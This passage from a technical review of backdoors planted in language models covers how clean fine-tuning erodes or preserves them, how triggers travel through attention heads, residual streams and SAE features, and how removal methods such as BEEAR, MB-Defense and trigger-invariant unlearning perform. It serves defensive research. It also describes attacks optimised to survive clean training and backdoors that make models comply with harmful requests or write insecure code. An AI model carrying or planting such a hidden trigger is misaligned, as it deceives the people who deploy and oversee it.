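| 30B | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

All three compatibilities are negative, so the formula correctly predicts erosion. The 7B model, which had the strongest backdoor and the least negative compatibility, kept the most of its backdoor. Strength and compatibility account for the ranking better than model size does, but three models are too few to establish a pattern, and gradients from networks of different sizes may not be directly comparable.

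Attackers can also optimise a backdoor to survive clean training. Zhan and colleagues raised the attack's success rate after clean training from 20% to 74% in the 7B model. A company therefore can't assume that a backdoor planted by an attacker will fade as fast as the ordinary ones in published experiments.

### A bound on the backdoor loss

Cui and colleagues go beyond a single step and try to limit how much a whole round of fine-tuning can damage a backdoor. Their bound is

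backdoor loss after ≤ backdoor loss before + (β/2)·Δ² − υ·G·Δ·cos

Δ is the greatest distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 if the clean and backdoor gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. G is an upper limit on the size of either gradient, β limits how abruptly the losses can change, and υ is a positive constant that depends on the network. The backdoor loss can rise by an amount that grows with the square of the distance moved, minus an amount that grows with the distance and the similarity of the gradients.

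Cui and colleagues assume that both losses are β-Lipschitz, meaning they can't change by more than β per unit of distance. They also assume that the gradients have limited size, the network uses linear or softmax activation functions, and fine-tuning doesn't make the model worse at the clean task. They take gradients with respect to the text's representation in the last layer, not the weights.

The bound is not very informative about long training. Its proof treats all of fine-tuning as one step along the clean gradient, whereas real training takes many steps, and the gradient changes between them. The squared term also dominates as the weights move farther. If β, υ and G are all 1 and the similarity is 0.6, the bound rules out a rise in the backdoor loss only while Δ is below 1.2. When Δ is 3, it allows a rise of 2.7, which is enough to ruin most backdoors. Cui and colleagues say that perfectly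 aligned gradients would prevent any rise in the backdoor loss, but their formula guarantees this only for a Δ of up to 2υG/β.

An upper bound can't prove forgetting either, because when the similarity is low, the formula allows the backdoor loss to rise a lot but doesn't require it to.

The proof has gaps. The squared term requires that the gradient change slowly as the weights change, which a Lipschitz loss doesn't ensure. The last term uses the maximum gradient size, G, where it should use the gradients' actual sizes. Because the term is subtracted, this makes the guarantee look stronger than it is, especially for a well-learned backdoor, whose gradient is close to zero. The proof also assumes that a change in the weights affects triggered and clean text in the same way, but in the toy model the backdoor survives only because the effects differ.

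An experiment by Cui and colleagues does fit the general idea. After clean training on film reviews, the success rate of a backdoor with a gradient similarity of 0.20 fell from 100% to 70%, while that of a backdoor with a similarity of 0.60 stayed at 100%. But 0.20 is positive, so on a simple reading of the one-step formula, clean training should have strengthened that backdoor too. Either the gradients changed during training or similarity in the last layer is a poor guide to similarity across all the weights. Two triggers are too few to tell which.

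### Narrow and wide basins

The one-step formula is least useful for a backdoor that the model has learned well. The weights are then near a minimum of the backdoor's loss, where the slopes are close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no change in that loss. The actual change depends mainly on how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum.

Researchers often picture this as a landscape in which each setting of the weights is a location, the loss is the height, and a basin is a region where the loss stays low. Near the bottom of a basin, the loss rises by roughly ½ · c · d², where d is the distance moved and c is the curvature, which measures how sharply the sides bend upwards. If c is 200, moving 0.1 from the bottom raises the backdoor loss by 1, which cuts the probability of the attacker's output from nearly 100% to about 37%. If c is 2, the same movement leaves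 the probability at 99%.

In *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) use this picture to explain why many backdoors disappear. They shifted the weights of poisoned models by controlled amounts in two perpendicular directions and measured the backdoor loss at each point. Ordinary poisoning had often left the model in a narrow, sharp basin. Clean fine-tuning can destroy such a backdoor without targeting it, because even a modest drift in the weights takes the model out of the basin. The models had only 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights, and the clean training covered film reviews, mathematics and general instructions.

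*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024), an earlier study of backdoored classifiers, described almost the reverse. It tracked the clean loss and the backdoor loss during fine-tuning for four attacks. The models often stayed in a "backdoor region" where both losses were low, even when fine-tuned on all the available clean data. Because the clean loss was already low there, minimizing it did not push the models out. The study suggests that a repair should move the model farther from its starting point.

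Both findings can be right, because a basin can be narrow in one direction and wide in another. The toy backdoor fails if either b or v falls by more than 5, but clean training changes only b, in smaller and smaller steps. So how long a backdoor lasts depends on how wide the basin is along the path clean training takes and how fast training moves along it. A map of the basin along only two of a billion directions can easily miss that path.

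*Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* provides further evidence that the effect of a weight change depends on its direction. Larger models tolerated random weight changes better, but the loss rose sharply in the worst-case directions for models of any size. The paper also argues that harmless fine-tuning should preserve a model's earlier abilities as long as the weights stay inside the basin for those abilities. It studies useful abilities such as mathematics and coding, but the same argument should apply to a backdoor if the backdoor has its own basin.

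The basin account also fits the strong effect of the learning rate in attempts to replicate the Sleeper Agents result. A large step may carry the model out of a basin where small steps would keep it. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* also derives that a high initial learning rate removes a backdoor faster, although its theory has only one basin.

Researchers could test this account more directly by saving the weights before and after clean training and measuring the backdoor loss at points along the line between them. If narrow basins cause forgetting, backdoors whose loss rises steeply near the start of that line should fade soonest.

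### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) focuses on how much data a model learned each behaviour from, rather than on the strength, compatibility or basin of the backdoor itself. It argues that language models are elastic, meaning that after further training, a model tends to return to what it learned from its largest body of data, usually the pre-training text.

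Ji and colleagues' theorem treats the model as a program that compresses text, since predicting tokens well is mathematically equivalent to compressing them well. It concerns a large dataset, a small one, and an even smaller disturbance added to them. If the large dataset is k times the size of the small one, then as the disturbance grows, the model's compression of the small dataset changes roughly k times as fast as its compression of the large one. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, with the small dataset as the softer spring, which stretches more.

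The theorem assumes that a larger model captures the data's structure to a greater depth and that response probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name the second assumption as their main theoretical limitation. The theorem also describes a model trained on all three datasets together, so it does not account for training order, which is central to any question about later training.

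Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of each model during fine-tuning. They compared the training loss when moving a later version back towards an earlier one with the loss when moving forwards. Moving back had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by a tiny margin (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a behaviour, such as giving safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 examples of its opposite. Models trained on more examples of the original behaviour lost it faster, and the decline slowed as they approached their original state.

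The backdoors that Xu and colleagues planted during instruction tuning mostly survived clean training, even though elasticity seems to predict that the model would forget them. The poisoned examples are a tiny fraction of the model's training data, and the pre-training text contains no link between Q and "positive", so a return to the pre-trained state should remove the backdoor. But the theorem doesn't strictly rule out survival, because it concerns a model's average fit to whole datasets. A model can return to its old behaviour on ordinary text and still react to a trigger that the text never contains.

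If the poison was in the pre-training data, the prediction is less clear. The model tends to return to its pre-trained state, which then includes the backdoor, and this favours persistence. But under the theorem, a dataset's influence resists later training because the dataset is large, and a few hundred poisoned documents are a small dataset. Elasticity also affects repairs made by safety training. This training normally uses far less data than pre-training, so later fine-tuning may undo the repair before it undoes the backdoor.

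Theory also gives conflicting predictions about how model size affects a backdoor's survival. Ji and colleagues found that larger models returned more strongly to their original state, which suggests that they should lose a backdoor sooner, but larger models also tolerate random changes to their weights better, which suggests that the backdoor should last longer. Experiments on further training show no consistent effect of size, so they don't favour either prediction.

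Huang, Chen and Dong tested how completely a model returns to its original state when its training is reversed. They trained models towards one behaviour, reversed the training until the behaviour was back at its original level, and then repeated the first training. Models that had received more of the first training relearned the behaviour faster. Even before the repeat, they assigned a higher probability to the examples from the first training than an untrained model did. In one run with safety data, the typical probability of each token was 35% after 1,024 steps of safety training and a full reversal in behaviour, compared with 25% in the model that had never seen the data.

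A pull towards the pre-trained state can't by itself explain that difference, because the models behaved alike but still differed according to their training history. None of these experiments involved a trigger, and the theory behind them applies to supervised fine-tuning on limited data. But for the company, they suggest a more sensitive measurement than the attack success rate. If it knows Q, it can compare the probability that the repaired model gives to "positive" on negative reviews with Q to the probability from a model that was never poisoned. A gap would reveal a remnant of the backdoor even if the attack no longer succeeded in any test.

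## Studies of backdoors inside the network

How quickly clean training erodes a backdoor and how much damage a repair causes both depend on which weights the backdoor shares with the model's ordinary abilities. Researchers can't detect this sharing from attack success rates, so several teams have traced how the trigger produces the attacker's output inside a poisoned model. In the models they have studied most closely, the trigger works partly through components that also handle ordinary text. Some other backdoors seem to depend on a few dozen components, though closer checks have weakened part of the evidence for this.

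### Heads, streams and patches

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

Each layer adds to the numbers at each token in two steps. Its attention heads first bring in information from earlier tokens, with different heads bringing in different information. Its multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's numbers separately and adds the result. A model with 8 billion weights might have 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all.

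Many components become active when a trigger appears, and most of them may have nothing to do with the attack. Activation patching separates causes from bystanders. Suppose the company runs its film classifier twice on the same bad review, once with wording Q and once with an ordinary instruction. It saves the output of one attention head from the run with Q and copies it into the other run. If "positive" becomes much more likely, that head's output carries something that helps cause the attack. A common score is

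recovery = (patched − untriggered) / (triggered − untriggered)

where each term is the logit of the attacker's output minus that of the normal output. If the difference is 5.5 with the trigger, −0.9 without it and 3.1 after patching, recovery is 4.0/6.4, or 62.5%. Ablation is the reverse test. Researchers disable a component while the trigger is present, for example by setting its output to zero, and check whether the attack fails.

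Single numbers in the residual stream rarely correspond to single concepts, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal numbers from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. One feature might be active on French text and another on legal citations. Researchers can delete or add a feature, which they call steering, and see how the output changes.

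### The Gaperon models

Much of this work uses models that their developers poisoned on purpose. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion weights, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The pre-training data included 25,600 English passages that switch to French after a sequence of three Latin words, and another 25,600 that switch to German after a different sequence. Each passage appeared once in training. On 1,000 new documents, the triggers worked about 90% of the time in the smallest model and 98% to 99% in the other two.

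These models suit the purpose because the triggers are known and harmless, so anyone can study them, and ordinary software can identify the language of the output. The poison also entered during pre-training on a realistic amount of data, whereas most laboratory backdoors come from brief fine-tuning. Godey and colleagues published the training data and many intermediate versions of the models, and researchers have since used the same models to test unlearning. The models know French very well, but German made up less than 1% of their training text, which affects most of the results.

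### Heads shared with ordinary French and German

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that matter most to each trigger. They patched each head's average output from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake trigger, which used other Latin words but had the same number of tokens. To find the heads that normally represent the output language, they repeated the procedure without any trigger, patching from texts that began in French or German into texts that began in English.

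They then compared the top ten heads from each search using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across three model sizes and two languages, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Two random lists would score below 0.01 on average. The models also used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so the poisoning did not create those heads.

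Some overlap is unsurprising, because the attack makes the model produce ordinary French or German. Disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, both after the trigger and after ordinary German, so a repair that removed those heads would also damage the models' German. In French, disabling them had almost no effect on either kind of text in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that so much French training gave the models several ways to produce French. If so, removing these heads would leave the French backdoor working, even though patching had identified them as important.

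### A path that language probes miss

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model and divides its path into three stages.

The trigger is nine tokens long. In layers 3 to 7 (counting from 0), attention heads gather information from all nine tokens into the position of the last one. The effect is spread across many heads. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of it, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%.

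Between layers 8 and 30, the trigger's information remains at that position in a form that is hard to recognise. The researchers trained a linear probe for each layer, a simple classifier that estimates from the residual stream whether a text is French or English. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but they classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers. Replacing the numbers at that one position, in any layer, stopped the switch to French, so the trigger's information was still there.

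In the last layer, the MLP turns the hidden information into high scores for French words. Patching this MLP alone recovered about 62% of the effect.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's usual direction for French. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the signal's path. They trained the probes on only 30 pairs of sentences, and in layers 16 to 29 they could not find a stable French direction to compare the signal with. A safer conclusion is that monitoring the middle of the network for signs of French will miss this trigger.

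The model makes every next-token prediction at this single position, and the researchers found that corrupting it to block the backdoor could produce nonsense. They did not measure the damage systematically. They had originally corrupted the trigger with random noise, which gave degenerate text in 6 of the 10 cases they inspected, so they repeated the main tests with common English words in place of the trigger. The path looked the same, and corrupting the position still removed about 95% of the effect.

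The two studies don't fully agree. The shared heads that Lasnier and colleagues found in this model include some in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues saw little happening. The teams used different control inputs and measured different outputs, which could explain the mismatch, but nobody has yet reconciled the results.

Kulumba and colleagues also tested the trigger's three words in the five other possible orders. Four of these still worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, complete reversal, worked 70% of the time. Scrambling the tokens within and between the words mostly stopped the trigger from working. Anyone checking whether a repair has removed a multi-word trigger should therefore try the words in other orders.

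### Detecting a trigger and switching it off

A component can respond perfectly to a trigger without helping to cause the attack. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) showed this in *LLM Forensics* by training SAEs on the two smaller Gaperon models. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or plain requests to translate into French or German. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1.0 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and none of the others.

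They then deleted the best features when the trigger was present, and added them one at a time to prompts without it. The table shows the best results from layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Figures in the same row can come from different SAEs.

| Where the features are | Best F1 | French on clean prompts after steering | Fall in triggered French after deletion | German on clean prompts after steering | Fall in triggered German after deletion |
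|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.0 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 1 point |
| MLP output | 1.0 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.0 | 89% | 79 points | 0% | 92 points |

All three places contain features that identify the trigger almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream were much use for controlling its effect. In the best runs, deleting them cut the rate of triggered French from 82% to 3% and of triggered German from 92% to 0%. The same feature had the highest F1 for both triggers in these runs, so it seems to detect that a trigger is present, not which language should follow.

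The layer where features are deleted also matters. In the residual stream after the last layer, deleting the features that best matched the French trigger had no useful effect, and the rate of French rose from 71% to 77%. By that layer, the model's computation has already determined that the output will be French, and these features apparently just reflect that.

The result is promising for removing backdoors, but incomplete. The tests used 100 prompts and scored only the language of the continuation, so they can't show how much other ability the model lost. Running the model through an SAE also changes its behaviour, and some SAEs stopped the language switch before the team had deleted anything. The most successful SAEs were extremely sparse, with a target of about one active feature per token, so they capture only crudely what the model is doing.

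The SAEs in the table were also trained on far more triggers than ordinary data would contain. Antoun and colleagues tested others trained without any triggers, to approximate an audit by somebody who doesn't know the trigger. At layer 26, deleting features from these SAEs reduced triggered French from 75% to 39% and triggered German from 92% to 39%. The team still needed triggered prompts to choose which features to delete. The largest Gaperon model, with 24 billion weights, remains untested in this way because its SAEs did not train reliably.

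### Backdoors in a few dozen heads

Backdoors planted by fine-tuning may be more concentrated. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used LoRA adapters to fine-tune Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. One backdoor made the models label world news as sport, another made them refuse ordinary requests with a fixed sentence, and a third made them comply with harmful requests. The researchers patched each attention head in turn to measure how much it raised the probability of the attacker's output, then set the highest-ranked heads to zero.

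| Model | Backdoor | Attack success before | 16 heads removed | 32 heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong news label | 100% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful compliance | 75.8% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong news label | 91.9% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful compliance | 78.9% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

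According to the paper's abstract and that of a retitled version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, removing about 3% of heads lowers the success rate by over 90%. Thirty-two heads are about 3% of the total, but disabling that many lowered the rate by over 90% in only two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. For the fixed refusal in Qwen, the success rate rose slightly when the number of disabled heads increased from 16 to 32.

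Yu and colleagues got larger reductions with a "backdoor vector", the sum of the average outputs of the 32 heads on triggered inputs. Subtracting this vector from the residual stream at the best layer reduced all three backdoors in Llama-2 to below 5%. In Qwen, the same step eliminated the wrong news label but left the fixed refusal at 25% and harmful compliance at 56%.

An independent reproduction, *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, checked what the models with the fixed refusal produced instead of it. With 32 heads disabled, Llama-2 gave the exact refusal on only 65% of triggered requests, but it still refused about 99% of them, often just replacing "I am sorry" with "We are sorry". The vector restored the share of good answers to only 46% of its normal level in Llama-2 and 28% in Qwen.

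Scoring by the exact sentence also led to the wrong layer for subtracting the vector in Llama-2. Layer 20 scored best, but layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. Disabling heads also harmed responses to ordinary requests, and in Qwen the harm began after only two heads were disabled. The reproduction covered only the fixed refusal, so the much larger reductions for the other two backdoors in Llama-2 may be more reproducible.

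The effect of disabling a head may also depend on how researchers disable it. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling single heads in the most important layers of Qwen2.5-7B lowered attack success by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. Yu and colleagues saw at most a four-point drop from disabling one head in the same model. *Backdoor Collapse* made the chosen head attend equally to every token instead of setting its output to zero, but the backdoors and the choice of heads also differed.

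### Smaller edits and shared features

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) defends against backdoors by editing individual neurons in the MLPs. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests and are planted either by fine-tuning or by editing the weights directly. The method searches for a short string that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. It then finds the neurons whose average activity changes most when the string is present and scales down their weights. Across six models with 7 to 70 billion weights, this reduced attack success by more than 95% while changing about 0.1% of neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their normal performance.

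That is the strongest evidence that local editing can repair a model with little effort, at least for this kind of backdoor. It is weaker evidence about where the attacker's own trigger operates, because the search is adapted from a technique for finding strings that break the safety training of models with no backdoor. The neurons it finds might therefore reflect a general weakness rather than the backdoor.

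The same study shows that a small edit can work against a backdoor even when the backdoor uses the model's normal mechanisms. In the middle layers of a poisoned Llama-2-7B, the representations of harmful requests with the trigger came to resemble those of harmless requests. The backdoor seems to work by moving a request across a boundary that the model already uses to decide whether to help. A few neurons may control this shift, even though much of the network takes part in writing the answer.

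Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for machinery that different backdoors have in common. They chose five SAE features in Qwen3-8B by comparing clean and poisoned models on three backdoors, then tested those features on four others. The best results for the four were:

| Backdoor not used to choose the features | Largest reduction in attack success from suppressing one feature |
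|---|---|
| Refusal of ordinary requests | 100% |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted by fine-tuning | 96% |
| Harmful advice when the user names a certain country | 81% |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted by editing weights | 42% |

No single feature worked in every case. The one that stopped the refusals had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. Suppressing another feature had no effect on that backdoor either, but adding it made the model give the wrong label on 89% of prompts with no trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features represent a general switch between modes of behaviour, though they say its exact role is still unclear. Anyone repairing a model by suppressing such a switch should check what else depends on it. The poor result for edited weights suggests that two backdoors with the same visible behaviour can work differently inside the network.

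### Choosing what to cut

The number of parts a backdoor uses determines how small an edit can be. The edit's harm to ordinary tasks depends separately on how much those parts contribute to them. Editing the Gaperon German trigger would be harmful because its heads also support ordinary German. Harmful-compliance backdoors planted by fine-tuning look like the best candidates for a small edit, and results from both Yu and colleagues and Li, Han and colleagues support this. Fixed refusals look worse, because a model can lose the exact sentence and keep refusing.

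The attacker's answer in the film classifier is "positive", which the model must still be able to give, so removing whatever produces that answer would lower the attack success rate but ruin the classifier. The company needs to break the connection between recognising Q and answering "positive". Since it knows Q, it could use patching to look for that connection in the residual stream before the last layers. It should judge the edit by whether bad reviews with Q become "negative", good reviews with Q remain "positive" and clean accuracy does not fall.

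It also matters whether the edit is permanent. A company can disable an attention head for good by setting some of its weights to zero. Most of these experiments instead subtract a vector or delete an SAE feature while the model is running, which leaves the backdoor in the weights.

Most of the evidence still comes from cases that are easy to study. The Gaperon triggers are harmless and switch on an ability the models already had, and the detailed tracing covers a single model with 8 billion weights. Some scanners look for odd attention patterns, such as the unusually similar heads described in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*. It is unclear how far these signs extend to triggers that read like ordinary instructions.

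None of these teams traced an instruction attack of the kind Xu and colleagues studied. The nearest case is the news-label backdoor, which used a whole sentence as its trigger, but its attackers also changed the labels. The model has to process a reworded instruction to know what to do, so this kind of trigger may overlap with ordinary instruction-following even more than a string of Latin words overlaps with ordinary French. Researchers could test this by patching between Q and an equally unusual paraphrase that was never poisoned, then checking whether the heads that matter for Q also matter for following other instructions.

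## Trials of methods that remove backdoors

A defender's choice of repair depends mainly on whether they know the trigger wording. A company that has found wording Q can train its classifier to answer correctly when Q appears. If the company only suspects a backdoor, it has no specific wording to train against. Most of the recent methods for this case plant or simulate a second backdoor and train the model to ignore it, in the hope that the original stops working too.

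### Repairs that use the trigger

The simplest repair is to train on counterexamples that contain the trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in models with 1 to 8 billion weights, then tried to remove them one at a time. They trained for 20 steps on web text, and in 1% of the samples they inserted the trigger but kept the original continuation. This generally stopped the targeted trigger from working.

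Huang and colleagues had similar success with agents that use software tools. They trained each agent either to continue the user's task when a known trigger appeared, or to announce the trigger, decline the malicious action and then continue. The malicious action disappeared in 37 of 40 runs and occurred 1% or 2% of the time in the other three.

The company should include both good and bad reviews with Q. If every review with Q is bad, the model can lower its loss by learning that Q means "negative", which would be a new backdoor with the opposite label.

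Gradient ascent can cause the same problem. It reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on poisoned examples. This makes the attacker's answer less likely but doesn't teach the model what to answer instead. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) explain that this can leave the trigger active with a different target. They call the effect trigger shifting and credit its discovery to an earlier paper, *Don't Shift the Trigger* (2026).

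Suppose a poisoned model sorts news into four topics, and a trigger in a business story makes it 98% sure that the topic is sport. It gives "world" a probability of 1.5%, "business" 0.4% and "science" 0.1%. If p is the probability of a label and η is the step size, gradient ascent pushes the scores behind these probabilities as follows:

change for the attacker's label = −η · (1 − p)

change for any other label = +η · p

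The score for "sport" falls by 0.02η. "World" gains 0.015η and the correct answer, "business", only 0.004η. The wrong answer that was already ahead therefore pulls further ahead. (Real training changes the weights behind the scores, so the movement is less neat.)

The attack success rate can miss this because it counts only the attacker's original label. In one comparison by Chapagain and colleagues, a related method that also penalises the attacker's answer reduced the share of bad film reviews that LLaMA-2 called "positive" from about 93% in the poisoned model to 6%. But accuracy on all reviews with the trigger was only 67%, against 79% for a model retrained without poison. Since about half the test reviews were good, the model must have called roughly 60% of the good ones "negative". The result is an average of three runs that varied widely, but it shows why the company should also measure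 accuracy on both good and bad reviews that contain Q.

Chapagain and colleagues propose training on pairs instead. Each pair contains the same text with and without the trigger, and the loss is

clean loss + 1.0 × change in prediction + 0.1 × change in representation + 0.05 × distance from the starting weights

The loss measures the change in prediction with a symmetric KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It measures the change in representation as the square of one minus the cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for the two texts. The loss penalises any difference that the trigger makes, regardless of which label becomes more likely.

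The team tested the method on 45 combinations of model, dataset and trigger. In 30 of them, it brought accuracy on triggered text closer to that of the retrained model than the best competing method did. It did badly with Mistral 7B on news topics when the trigger was an unusual sentence structure. The model still gave the attacker's label to 69% of the triggered stories, and the best competing method did about as badly.

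In one test on Qwen2, the attacker's label appeared in 41% of cases without the last term, compared with 9% with it. This result is hard to reconcile with the advice in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* to move a model farther from its starting point.

The team estimated the trigger by clustering the training data and looking for suspicious groups of examples. They did not measure how accurate the clustering was, so a failed repair could be due to the clustering or to the repair method itself. A company using this method would also need the poisoned data, which it won't have if it downloaded a finished model. All the tests involved text classification.

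### BEEAR and the trigger's internal effect

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has far too many possible phrases to search through. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, searched the model's internal activations instead. They had noticed that in six backdoored models, a trigger shifted these activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt, so a single vector might stand in for the unknown trigger.

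The defender starts with a set of harmful requests and freezes the weights. They look for a vector δ that makes the model begin to comply when they add it at the last five tokens in layer 9:

δ = the vector that minimises the average of (loss on "Sure" − loss on a refusal)

They then freeze δ and train the weights to refuse despite it, while preserving ordinary helpfulness:

new weights = those that minimise (loss on refusals with δ) + (loss on ordinary answers without δ)

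The repaired model may still respond to some other vector, so the defender repeats the search and correction until the model's score on a general test of helpfulness stops changing. Adversarial training in the Sleeper Agents experiment also alternated between these two steps, but it searched for prompts rather than vectors.

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight models with 7 billion weights each. Seven had backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. In GPT-4's scoring, these backdoors worked 76% to 95% of the time before BEEAR and at most 7.5% of the time afterwards.

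The eighth model had a copy of the insecure-code backdoor from Sleeper Agents. It wrote insecure code in 8 of 17 triggered tests before the repair and in none afterwards. With only 17 tests, the true rate after the repair could be as high as about 16%. The defenders also took their examples of unwanted code from a held-out part of the attackers' dataset, an advantage a real defender would rarely have.

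The repair took about 0.1 hours. An alternative that searched for a 12-token phrase took more than 20 hours and worked well only when the trigger was at the end of the prompt, where the method searched. The attack's success rate then fell to 3%, but it stayed at 72% when the trigger was at the beginning.

Helpfulness scores rose slightly in all eight models, but the attacks had damaged some of them badly. One model's score rose from 3.6 to 4.2, still below the original Llama 2 chat model's 6.4.

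BEEAR requires the defender to specify what the model should not do. Zeng and colleagues warn that it may fail if the attacker wanted something outside that description, such as a particular web address in the answer. To apply BEEAR to the film classifier, the company could search for a vector that makes the classifier label bad reviews "positive". But an unpoisoned classifier probably has such a vector too, since it must somehow represent the difference between good and bad reviews. Training the classifier to ignore that vector could damage its ability to tell them apart.

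### MB-Defense and decoy backdoors

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents a defence for developers who do their own instruction tuning. Before training, the developer adds four decoy backdoors to the data. Each pairs a rare token with a string of random words and replaces 1% of the examples. This is meant to make the model process the decoys and any backdoor already in the data in a similar way, so that breaking the decoys also breaks the attacker's backdoor.

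After instruction tuning, the developer takes 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check, and makes copies that contain the decoy triggers. The developer then trains the model on the ordinary loss for the correct response plus 0.1 times a second loss, which shrinks as the correct response to a decoy trigger becomes more likely than the random words.

Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of a set of 52,000 instructions, using four kinds of trigger and two target behaviours (hostile answers and refusals). They applied the defence to four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The attack success rate was at most 3.7% in every combination.

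The number of decoys mattered a great deal. The table shows success rates for the hostile-answer attacks on Qwen3-1.7B.

| Decoys | Rare token | Sentence structure | Fixed sentence | Chatbot's writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.3% | 43.6% | 95.9% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

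With six decoys, the defence made three of the four attacks more successful than with no defence. Kim and Lee suggest that so many decoys teach the model to give a special response to anything odd in its input. The researchers knew the attackers' triggers, so they could measure each result and see that four decoys were clearly the best choice. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't run that test, and might not notice that the defence had strengthened the attack.

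The content of the decoys also matters. When Kim and Lee replaced the random words with meaningful sentences, attacks on Llama-2-7B still succeeded up to 80% of the time after the defence, and the model was much worse at following clean instructions.

Even the successful version reduced clean accuracy. Kim and Lee report a loss of less than 7%, but they measured it against the poisoned models, which the attack had already damaged. An unpoisoned Qwen3-8B followed 90.4% of the test instructions, and the defended versions followed 76.6% to 88.9%.

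The model's activations provide some evidence that the decoys merge with the attacker's backdoor. In Llama-2-7B, the decoy triggers and the attacker's trigger shifted the activations in directions that overlapped far more than random directions would. But for the rare-token trigger, a harmless nonsense token produced about as much overlap as a decoy did. The evidence is stronger for triggers based on sentence structure or writing style.

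The defence can't repair a finished model, because the developer has to plant the decoys during instruction tuning. The 128 examples are enough only for the last stage.

### Removing one backdoor to suppress others

Bouger and colleagues tested whether removing one backdoor affects others in the same model. They planted eight backdoors through further training on web text. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. The backdoors made the model switch to French or German, write something positive or negative, print one of two fixed sentences, or write only in capitals or only in lower case.

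A control run without counterexamples used the same 20 steps, each with 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 84 million tokens in total. All the backdoors survived.

When 1% of the samples contained counterexamples for a single trigger, some of the other backdoors also stopped working. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German, capitals or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. The fixed-sentence backdoors kept working almost every time unless the training targeted their own group, and even then, removing one did not always suppress the other. But removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some other kinds of backdoor. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of language or style.

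To explain the pattern, they measured how much each removal changed the output of every attention head and MLP on text with a given trigger, and compared this with the changes made by removing that trigger directly. The more similar the two sets of changes were, the lower the remaining attack success rate (average rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B). The success rate stayed high until the changes were similar enough, then dropped sharply, so partial progress is hard to detect from the model's behavior. The internal measurement doesn't help someone who lacks the trigger, because it requires text that contains it.

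Bouger and colleagues propose that defenders plant backdoors of their own and then remove them. Their experiment on the Gaperon models comes closest to testing this, because the French and German triggers dated from pre-training and the team added the other backdoors later. Removing the new lower-case backdoor from the 8-billion-weight model weakened both the French and German backdoors.

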